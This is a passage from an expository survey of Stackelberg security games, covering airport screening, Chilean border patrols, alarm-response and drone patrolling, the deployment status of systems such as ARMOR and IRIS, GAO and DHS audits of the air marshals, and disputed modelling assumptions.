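In simulations with random payoffs, screening by both flight and risk level scored higher than screening by risk level alone or screening everyone alike. Only the size of the gap is informative, as with ARMOR's scores against the uniform lottery.

Brown and colleagues give an example with nine passengers, three in each of three categories, and two machines that can each take six people. A passenger can go through either machine or both. Even this small example allows 273 assignments, and Sinha and colleagues put the number in the real screening problem above 10³³. Strategy generation, which had worked for the air marshals' game, did badly here because a good mixture needs too many different assignments. The researchers stopped it after 1,000 rounds, often before it had reached the best answer.

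They worked with averages instead, one for each category and machine combination. In the small example, the averages might put 3 passengers through the first machine alone, 2.8 through both and 3.2 through the second alone. A lottery over real assignments can't always produce such averages, because each assignment moves whole passengers. It always can if, for any two machine limits, either one covers all the passengers the other does or they have no passengers in common. Here the limits only partly overlap, because passengers who go through both machines count against both limits.

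The group's program removes the overlap by splitting one machine's limit into two whole-number quotas, one for passengers who use both machines and one for those who use that machine alone. In the example, splitting the second machine's limit of six does not work, because quotas of 3 and 3 are too small for the average of 3.2 passengers and quotas of 2 and 4 are too small for the average of 2.8. Splitting the first machine's limit into 3 and 3 fits both of its averages. If neither limit can be split without changing the averages, the program tries the nearest whole-number splits and mixes the resulting plans. This is not guaranteed to find the best answer in general, but it matched the theoretical maximum in every test.

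These results assume that the attacker gains exactly what the agency loses. Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Get Me to My GATE On Time*, drop that assumption and show that with several types of attacker the problem is NP-hard, even when only average allocations are computed. Keeping one type off a flight may require full screening of everyone in that type's category. Choosing which types to keep off then resembles the knapsack problem, with passenger numbers as weights and the likelihood of each type as its value.

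The screening game is static. It solves each time window of the day separately, and the machines do not move. In 2016 Schlenker and colleagues wrote that the TSA appeared to be moving forward with the model, and in 2018 Sinha and colleagues wrote that it was under evaluation. There seem to be no later public reports, no published results and no sign of national adoption, so the game counts as tested but not fielded.

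### Night posts in Chile and traffic police in Israel

The Carabineros, Chile's national police, watch the country's northern border from fixed vantage points with night goggles and heat sensors. They have few officers for such a long, harsh border, so neighbouring precincts pair up, and once a week each pair sends a joint team to one post from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. The system in *Building real stackelberg security games for border patrols* (2017) chooses the post and the night for each team.

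A target in this game is a post on a particular night, so a pair with four posts has 28 targets a week and one team. This is a small version of the basic game. The attacker may be a drug trafficker, a smuggler of other goods or someone arranging illegal entry, and each type has its own payoffs.

Most of the work went into the payoffs, which the researchers estimated from arrests between 1999 and 2013. They treated foreign cities near the border as starting points and clusters of arrests inside Chile as destinations. A crossing area is more attractive if it has more kilometres of road and if the whole trip through it is shorter:

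attractiveness = kilometres of road in the area / length of the trip.

The share of crime that passes through an area is proportional to e raised to λ times the area's attractiveness, the same form as quantal response. With λ = 50, the main setting, two areas on 200 km trips, one with 12 km of road and the other with 8 km, would receive about 73% and 27% of the traffic. The attacker's reward is the traffic multiplied by the average gain from each crime. Like the rangers' patrol records, arrest records may make a crossing that the police never watched appear safe.

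The schedule hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of arrest clusters. It was more sensitive to λ, especially when λ was low, because the model then spreads crime evenly over the border and the police spread out to match.

The precinct pairs are fixed for a month. The researchers also solved the harder problem of choosing the pairs, where the odd ring that caused errors in ERASER-C returns whenever three precincts all border one another. With extra conditions to rule out the impossible plans, the program handled about 20 precincts, while listing every assignment worked only for fewer than 12. *Coordinating resources in Stackelberg Security Games* (Bucarey, Casorrán and colleagues, 2021) later developed the work on choosing pairs further.

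The Carabineros received working software. Planners can forbid or require a post, or draw a new schedule if they dislike the first. As in IRIS, repeated redrawing risks changing the probabilities. But the published results come from a simplified case modelled on the border, and the researchers left the comparison of crime before and after for later. In 2018, Sinha and colleagues listed drug interdiction in Chile and Argentina as under test.

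They also listed traffic monitoring in Israel, which was likewise at the test stage as of 2018. Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus had published a security game for allocating traffic police there in 2017. Drivers who speed are more like fare evaders than terrorists, and they offend often enough for a trial to count the offences.

### Where to wait for an alarm

A guard who patrols without sensors learns of an attack only by coming across it. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) adds an alarm that goes off whenever an attack begins but may leave its location unclear. For example, a drone's camera may spot a pickup truck in a closed part of a reserve without showing where the poachers are heading. The attacker can see the guard, as in the earlier patrolling games.

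If the alarm never misses an attack, the guard's best plan is to wait at the place with the strongest response. Walking around while waiting does no better, because an attacker who watches can strike when the guard is at the point on the route with the weakest response.

A made-up building shows how to choose that place. Four equally valuable rooms open onto a lobby, each one minute away, so walking between rooms takes two minutes. An attack takes four minutes. From the lobby, the guard can check one room after one minute and another after three, but a third only after five, which is too late. From inside a room, the guard protects that room and can reach two of the others, after two minutes and four. The table shows the share of attacks the guard stops with each of three alarms. The middle alarm comes from an example by Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti. It indicates the right room 60% of the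 time, each wrong room 10% of the time, and no location in the remaining 10%.

| What the alarm shows | Guard waits in the lobby | Guard waits in a room |
|---|---|---|
| The exact room | 100% | 100% |
| The right room 60% of the time | 75% | 83% |
| Only that an attack has begun | 50% | 67% |

The central position is the worse of the two unless the alarm is exact. An ambiguous alarm can make the guard miss up to a third of the attacks here, but it causes no misses if the guard has time to check every suspect room. An alarm that showed only which pair of rooms the attack was in would be as good as an exact one. Without any alarm, no patrol of this building could stop more than half the attacks, because a guard can visit at most two rooms in any four minutes.

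The problem has two parts. In the *signal response game*, an alarm sounds while the guard is at a given place, and the defender sets the probabilities of taking different routes, each of which reaches all its stops in time. In the *patrolling game*, the defender decides where the guard should be when there is no alarm. If the alarm is reliable, the solver works out the response from every place and picks the place with the best result, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the signal response game.

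| Part of the problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Response on a line or ring | Easy |
| Response on a tree-shaped map | NP-hard |
| Response on any map | Hard even to approximate closely |
| Waiting place, reliable alarm | Easy once the responses are known |
| Patrol, alarm that misses some attacks | PSPACE-hard |

Corridor patrols are easy to compute because a guard who walks back and forth has always checked one unbroken stretch, so the solver needs to track only its two ends. On a branching map, the guard may have checked any combination of branches, so the solver must track many more possibilities.

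The last row comes from *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017), which reports earlier work on missed attacks. Waiting remains the best plan while the alarm misses few attacks, but above some miss rate the guard should patrol a circuit of targets and respond to alarms along the way. In the made-up building, if the alarm shows no location and misses a quarter of the attacks, a guard waiting in a room stops ¾ · ⅔ = ½ of them. That is no more than a patrol could stop without an alarm, so the guard should start patrolling at that miss rate or a lower one. In a simulated case based on the Expo 2015 world's fair in Milan, waiting remained best with a false-alarm rate of up to 30%.

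With a reliable alarm, several guards should also stand still, each at a chosen post. Basilico, Celli and colleagues ask how many guards are needed so that at least one can reach each target in time. On a general map, this is as hard as a standard covering problem that fast methods cannot even approximate well. On a tree, a simple rule finds the minimum by starting at the outermost places, working inwards, and posting a guard only when a post further in would be too far from some target to reach it in time.

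The guards' response also depends on whether they can communicate. With radios, a controller can choose all their routes together and avoid sending two guards to the same room. If each guard draws a route separately, the routes will sometimes overlap. In simulation, methods for choosing these routes handled more than 100 targets and 15 guards.

An attacker with several people can strike one target, wait for a lone guard to respond to the alarm, and then strike another. De Nittis and Gatti (2018) model this in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, with the Paris attacks of November 2015 as their example. In the four-room building, a guard with an exact alarm can stop two simultaneous attacks but not three. If the number of attackers is fixed, the best plan can be computed in reasonable time, but the defender rarely knows that number. Guessing one too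 many or one too few can leave the defender with a tiny fraction of what a correct guess would have secured. None of this work on alarms went beyond theory and simulation.

### When a drone can bluff

Because drones can spot poachers but cannot arrest them, Haifeng Xu and colleagues proposed a security game in 2018 that allocates rangers and drones together. A drone that spots an attacker alerts any ranger posted nearby. It can also turn on a light or siren, even as a bluff when no ranger is near. The allocation is static except that a nearby ranger moves to respond to an alert.

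The bluff works as long as the poacher, having seen the signal, still does better by leaving. Let p be the chance that a ranger is near, G the poacher's gain if he finishes, and L his loss if a ranger catches him. The drone always signals when a ranger is near, and signals with probability q when none is. The poacher leaves if

p · L ≥ (1 − p) · q · G.

The left side is what he risks by ignoring the signal, and the right side is what he could gain. Equivalently, a real ranger must back at least G / (G + L) of all signals.

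Suppose a ranger is close enough to respond 20% of the time (p = 0.2), and a poacher gains 1 if he succeeds (G) and loses 2 if he is caught (L). Without signals, he expects 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.4, so he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. With signals, the drone can bluff up to half the time when no ranger is near (q = 0.5). It then signals in 60% of cases, and a third of those signals are genuine. The poacher leaves whenever he sees a signal and succeeds in the other 40% of cases. The same rangers therefore prevent three times as many attacks, though they catch no one. If the drone always signalled, only one signal in five would be genuine, and the poacher would ignore them.

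The poacher has to know roughly how often the signals are genuine, which he can learn only from experience or from other poachers. A poacher who has never seen a drone may flee from every light or ignore them all. Xu and colleagues showed that allocating the rangers and drones is NP-hard even when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. They tested their method on simulated games.

### Stronger locks and limited batteries

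Fixed defences can also slow an attacker down instead of alerting guards. In *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023), the defender divides a budget of fixed defences among the sites, and each unit adds one step to the time an attack takes there. The defender also chooses a Markov patrol policy for one guard, whom the attacker can watch at all times.

If every site is one step from every other, the guard can choose each next site with a fixed probability π, wherever the last visit was. An attack that takes τ steps then fails with probability

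1 − (1 − π)^τ.

For the five rooms from the section on patrolling games, with two-step attacks and π = 1/5, this gives 0.36 as before. If a better lock raises τ to 3 in one room, the guard can visit that room on about 15% of steps instead of 20% and spend the time saved on the others, which raises protection to about 0.38 in all five. If the extra step is taken from another room, where an attack would then take only one step, protection falls to 0.33. John and colleagues prove that on such a map, with this type of patrol, the budget should be spread as evenly as possible.

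An even spread is not best on every map. In one numerical example, three sites lie on one side and two on the other, every move takes the guard across, and the budget is 20 steps.

| Defences | Three-site side | Two-site side | Lowest chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 55.6% |
| Optimised | 6, 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 60.1% |

The guard visits each site on the larger side less often, so defences there are worth more. The result is still theoretical, the gain is modest, and the method covers only a few regular map shapes in which every move takes the same time.

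Unlike walking guards, drones must fly back to recharge. Mareddy (2026), in *Energy as a Concealable State*, models a drone that protects four neighbouring targets far from its base. The attacker sees the drone's position but not its battery level. He can still infer the level from the route, since a drone that drifts towards its base is probably running low, and attack while it is away.

Mareddy first measured how much protection a given battery allows. Each move uses one unit of charge, the drone follows a simple rule that keeps it near the targets whenever possible, and the attacker always makes the most damaging choice.

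| Battery capacity | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 70% |

The drone flies over a grid of 25 cells, where the longest round trip takes 16 moves, so a capacity of 12 may be too small for it to spend any useful time at its destination. Above 12, protection generally rises with capacity and levels off at about 70%.

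Mareddy then let programs for the drone and the attacker learn by playing each other. When each adapted only to the other's latest behaviour, the share of attacks stopped fell from 25% in the first half of training to 9% in the second. A method that averages over past behaviour was steadier, and in one run it stopped about 87% of attacks with a capacity of 20. That result is little guide to real security because the learned attacker was probably weak. With the same capacity, the simple rule stopped only 25% against the most damaging attacker.

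The drone might hide its battery level by recharging at irregular times, sometimes with plenty of charge left, but it would then leave the targets more often. Mareddy has not yet finished testing whether an attacker with a memory learns to exploit the recharging or whether the drone learns to disguise it.

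## Continued use, outside checks and disputed assumptions

Researchers still cite ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT as proof that security games work in practice, usually relying on papers written when the systems were new. Some later papers overstate how far security games have been used. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists GUARDS and TRUSTS as deployed, although their developers describe only tests. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) counts the screening of more than 800 million US air passengers a year among the uses of security games, but the TSA only evaluated the screening model.

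### Which systems are still in use

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) gives the status of five systems, and Perrault and colleagues describe most of them again in 2020. Both are developers' accounts, since Sarit Kraus worked on ARMOR and TRUSTS and Tambe is one of Perrault's co-authors. The latest confirmation from an agency is in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Air marshal officials told GAO's auditors that they used IRIS to randomise their international coverage.

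| System | Agency | Start | Last confirmed | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | August 2007 | About 2017 | Unknown since | Perrault and colleagues |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | October 2009 | 2016 by the agency, 2020 by developers | Unknown since | GAO; Perrault and colleagues |
| GUARDS | TSA | 2009 | 2012, under evaluation | Tested only | *Game Theory for Security*; Kraus |
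| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | April 2011 | 2016 | Unknown since | Kraus |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | 2012 | 2013, field trial | Tested only | Kraus; Perrault and colleagues |
| PAWS | Rangers in several countries | 2014 | 2020 | Field-tested; regular use unknown | Perrault and colleagues |
| Threat screening game | TSA | 2016 | None | Tested only | Perrault and colleagues |
| Border posts | Carabineros, Chile | 2017 | 2018, under test | Tested only | 2018 survey by Sinha and colleagues |
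| Traffic enforcement | Traffic police, Israel | 2017 | 2018, under test | Tested only | 2018 survey by Sinha and colleagues |

The latest date in the table is 2020. An agency can keep or drop a program without announcing it publicly, so "unknown" could mean either. Apart from the air marshals' statement to GAO, the dates come from researchers, mostly those who built the systems. The builders know when an agency adopts their software but may not hear when it stops.

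Perrault and colleagues write that the TSA evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful. The TSA is independent of the developers, but the air marshals are part of the TSA. In 2009, GAO reviewed an independent evaluation of how the marshals cover flights, but it dated from July 2006, three years before IRIS.

### What auditors found about the air marshals

The officials' description of IRIS differs from the developers'. According to GAO, officials from the air marshal service and the rest of the TSA meet every quarter to decide what percentage of US carriers' flights to cover into and out of each country and airport. Every month they revisit these decisions and choose specific flights. They use the computer program only after that, to make the pattern unpredictable. The developers say that IRIS calculates the coverage itself from ratings of the flights. If the officials' account is complete,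 the meetings set most of the coverage and the game only varies it. But the account is brief, and the meetings' decisions may have entered IRIS as flight ratings.

The service made other decisions about the marshals without using a game. It first divided them between domestic and international flights to cover as many flights as its staff and travel budget allowed. GAO objected that covering fewer but riskier flights might be better. For domestic flights, the service asked 30 TSA experts in 2014 which areas to focus on, but did not collect their views systematically or assign values to the risks. It hoped to have a tool in seven to ten years that would score the risk of each domestic flight.

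GAO also criticised how the service measured its own performance. The service's coverage score averaged how closely it had met its targets in 11 categories of flight. If it covered 150% of the target number of flights in one category and 50% in another, the average would be 100%, which was the goal, but an attacker would choose a flight from the second category. For this reason, security games score a schedule by the target that an attacker would find most attractive. The service began reporting all 11 results to its leadership in 2017.

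None of this measures whether the marshals prevent attacks. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives dogs, but none on whether the marshals, who cost about $800 million a year, deterred anyone. Testers can check a checkpoint by trying to smuggle something past it, but they have no similar way to test whether the marshals' schedule prevents hijackings. Officials replied that deterrence is hard to measure. Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* quotes GAO's point that extra marshals may add little deterrence beyond some number, and that the TSA needed to know that number.

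The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), the TSA's parent department, was harsher. *FAMS’ Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (DHS OIG, 2017) reported limitations in what the service (FAMS) contributes to aviation security. The TSA rejected two of the report's five recommendations. DHS OIG (2018) found that the service also could not show how ground activities costing about $272 million helped the TSA's mission.

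A third audit, DHS OIG's *FAMS’ Contribution to International Flight Security is Questionable* (2018), examined whether marshals could stop a bomb during a flight. It found vulnerabilities and identified $394 million that the government could put to better use. The audit did not cover scheduling, but it bears on the game's assumption that a marshal on board makes an attack less attractive. That assumption is plausible for hijackers, but if a marshal could not stop a bomb, a bomber would gain as much from attacking a guarded flight as an unguarded one, and no schedule would deter him. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far this applies.

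The service stopped setting annual targets for domestic and international flights in March 2018, according to GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024). HSToday's *Federal Air Marshals Suffer from Scheduling Unpredictability, Sleep Deprivation* reports that the new strategy expanded certain high-risk missions that the service learns of about 72 hours ahead. Marshals on those missions are not available for a randomised schedule. GAO's 2024 testimony does not mention IRIS, but it reports that the TSA had commissioned several studies of deterrence, including one on how attackers shift to other targets. GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, without giving the studies' results.

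From 2019 to 2023, the TSA also sent marshals in groups of more than 200 to the Mexican border for duties such as escorting detainees, according to FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service*. The inspector general found that the TSA could not tell how this affected air security because it had no baseline goals for the marshals' daily work, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts air security* (2024). Marshals who went to the border believed that fewer flights had marshals on board as a result, but investigators found no evidence of this, according to FEDagent's *TSA Not Assessing Risk When Sending Air Marshals to Border*.

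### Evidence when attacks are rare

Even a diligent agency would struggle to measure the effect because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 61% under the old schedule and 78% under the new one. Someone who initially thought the new schedule was equally likely to halve the rate or do nothing should, after ten years without an attack, raise the probability that it works from 50% to only 56%. Ruling out the old rate at the usual 5% significance level would take about 60 years without an attack. Even then, the attackers might have gone to another airport.

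Kraus wrote in 2016 that only TRUSTS had been "truly evaluated in the field". Researchers cannot run experiments on real terrorists, and practical constraints at the agencies limited direct comparisons between schedules. On the Los Angeles Metro, the game's schedules beat randomly generated ones, even though officers could adjust the random schedules to what they saw that day. The blind tests of PAWS's risk maps came later.

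The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about whether a schedule reduces attacks, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the game itself | ARMOR against a uniform lottery | How much better placement is worth if the model is right | Whether the model is right |
| Opinions of users and experts | The TSA's review of IRIS | Whether staff find the schedules usable and sensible | How attackers see them |
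| Mock attackers | The Coast Guard's team in Boston | How patrols look to someone planning an attack | Whether a few role-players think like real attackers |
| Laboratory games | Volunteers choosing gates to attack | Which schedule does better against people who make mistakes | Whether terrorists make the same mistakes |
| Field trials with a comparison | Fare inspections in Los Angeles | Which method catches more real offenders | Whether fewer people offend |

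Tests with mock attackers and laboratory games are about equally useful. The mock attackers in Boston knew more about ports and terrorism than the laboratory volunteers, but only the laboratory allows a controlled comparison of two schedules. Kraus reports that strategies that allow for human error also did better when security experts played the attackers, so the advantage does not depend on using novices.

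All the evidence for the systems that protect against terrorism comes from the first four rows. For the group's fuller evaluation, Perrault and colleagues refer to a 2017 study led by Taylor, which uses whatever data were accessible. Covert tests, like those at airport checkpoints, would help with the narrower question of how often a guard who is present stops an attack, which is a required input to the games.

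### If the attacker cannot watch

Every deployed system assumes that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. He may not, especially if the guards work under cover or are hard to watch. He would then have to choose without seeing the defender's strategy, and the right solution would be a Nash equilibrium. The defender seldom knows whether the attacker knows the probabilities.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the defender's best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so she can use it whether or not the attacker observes it first. This holds when a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of it. If there are several Nash equilibria, she can play her part of any one of them without knowing which one the attacker is playing. Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place.

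In the game with four targets and two guards, the best coverage was 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which made every target worth 0 to the attacker. If he cannot see the coverage, he has to choose his targets with probabilities that give the defender no reason to move a guard. When the attack comes at a guarded target, the guard saves her 1 at target 1 or 2, 3 at target 3 and 8 at target 4. The attacker therefore chooses the four targets with probabilities of 24/59, 24/59, 8/59 and 3/59, which makes a guard worth 24/59 to her at any of them.

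The defender's coverage is the same as before, but her expected loss rises from 0.5 to about 1.32 because the attacker no longer always chooses target 1. The schedule is therefore safer to rely on than the expected loss calculated for it.

Air marshals' tours break the condition because a marshal who can fly a round trip cannot cover only one of its flights. In the earlier example with three flights and two tours, the best commitment was to leave the marshal at home so that the attacker would choose the least important flight. If the attacker cannot see that the marshal is at home, flying is always better than staying there. Such conflicts were extremely rare in Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments, but the assumption that attackers can observe the guards still deserves the most scrutiny for marshals, who are the hardest guards to observe and have the most complicated schedules.

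The equivalence also fails if the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose he attacks two of three targets and the defender has one guard:

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender's loss, unguarded | Defender's loss, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The attacker always attacks target 1 and chooses between targets 2 and 3. If he knows the coverage, the defender should guard target 3 a quarter of the time and target 1 otherwise. Target 3 is then worth only 3 to him, the same as target 2, and if he chooses target 2, she loses 1 there and 1 at target 1. If he cannot know the coverage, she cannot influence his choice. A guard saves 4 at target 1 and at most 2 at target 3, so she keeps the guard at target 1, he attacks targets 1 and 3, and she loses 10. She therefore needs to know whether he can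 observe the coverage. In Korzhyk and colleagues' tests, the best strategies for the two cases differed in a relatively large share of games of this kind. They suggest modeling the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker can observe as part of the game.

These results do not cover an attacker who can see where a moving guard is.

### When a tie goes the wrong way

The usual argument for breaking ties in the defender's favour is that a very slight change in her strategy would make an indifferent attacker strictly prefer the option that is better for her. Tambe, Jain and colleagues repeat this argument in *Game Theory for Security*.

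Bulinski and colleagues show that the calculated strategy is nevertheless fragile. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for him but worse for the leader. If both players' payoffs are random numbers, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either one fixed action and stable, or a mixture of actions and unstable.

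The two-by-two game with rows a and b shows why. As long as the follower replies with d, the leader gains by playing a more often, so she raises its share to two thirds, where he is about to switch to c. At that point she averages 4.67 if he plays d and 2.67 if he plays c. Any best mixture lies at a switching point like this, because the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate until the follower changes his reply. Bulinski and colleagues also prove that the drop in her payoff there is unlikely to be tiny compared with the range of the payoffs.

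The leader loses little by moving away from the exact solution. If she plays a 60% of the time, the follower prefers d by 0.2 and she still averages 4.6. The theorem therefore does not refute the usual defence, which is about the payoff she can get close to. It shows that she should not use the exact solution, and that a very small change from it may not be enough if the follower sometimes chooses a slightly worse reply.

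The theorem does not strictly apply to security games, because their payoffs are not independent random numbers. Many payoffs are equal, since they depend only on the attacked target and its coverage. But the four-target game has the same weakness. At its equilibrium the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 4, but the defender loses 0.5 if he chooses target 1 and 4.67 if he chooses target 4. She can make target 1 better for him than every other target by half a point with coverage of about 0.40, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.69, which raises her loss only from 0.5 to 0.60.

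Ties don't cause this problem when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as in the ferry model, because targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. PROTECT's model of an imperfect attacker doesn't need a tie-breaking rule either. The concern applies mainly to ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS. It is most serious for IRIS, because restrictions on tours can prevent the small shift in coverage that the usual argument for the tie-breaking assumption relies on.

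Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, finds another obstacle when outcomes are uncertain and the players dislike risk. In one example, the leader does best if the follower splits evenly between two actions, but the follower will do this only if he is exactly indifferent between them. Any small change by the leader makes him strictly prefer one, so no adjustment can produce the even split. Sinha gives two conditions that together prevent this problem. In his experiments on wildlife protection, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender had to move patrols accordingly.

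### Payoffs that outsiders cannot see

All these results take the payoffs as given. The agencies keep the payoffs secret because a list of target values would help an attacker. Krever and colleagues point out that outsiders can reconstruct patrol routes from maps, as well as the scheduling rules, but not the target values. Researchers have therefore often tested their methods on random payoffs, as the developers of ASPEN did.

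Random payoffs make the defender's task too easy. Suppose she has 99 possible actions and every payoff is a random number between 0 and 1. The attacker responds to each action according to his own payoffs, which are unrelated to hers, so she receives a random number. The best of 99 such numbers averages 0.99, so she can get almost the maximum with one fixed action and hardly needs to randomise.

Something similar happens in random security games. If there are many targets, one of them will probably be attractive to the attacker and nearly worthless to the defender, and a little coverage of the other targets is enough to send him there. Krever and colleagues prove that with a single guard the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of targets. Real targets fit this pattern less well, since a crowded terminal, for example, matters a great deal to both sides.

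Their benchmark, GUARD (unrelated to the TSA's GUARDS), replaces random payoffs with values based on public data. For wildlife games, it uses 3,183 positions recorded for six elephants in Cameroon's Lobéké National Park between 2002 and 2007. For cities, it takes 23,607 power, medical, police, court and school sites in the New York area from an open map and values them using US census counts of people living nearby. Sinha's wildlife experiments use the elephant data.

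GUARD lets researchers compare solvers on more realistic games, but it cannot show whether an agency's own estimates are right. Elephant locations do not show what a poacher earns or fears, and census figures do not include the publicity that ARMOR's experts counted in their payoffs.

Auditors with security clearance could check the real estimates. In its 2016 audit, GAO found that the air marshal service recorded which international destinations it covered but not why it had chosen them. An official replied that such records would be so highly classified that they would have little practical use. GAO answered that even records classified at the highest level would let the service and its overseers review the decisions and learn from them.
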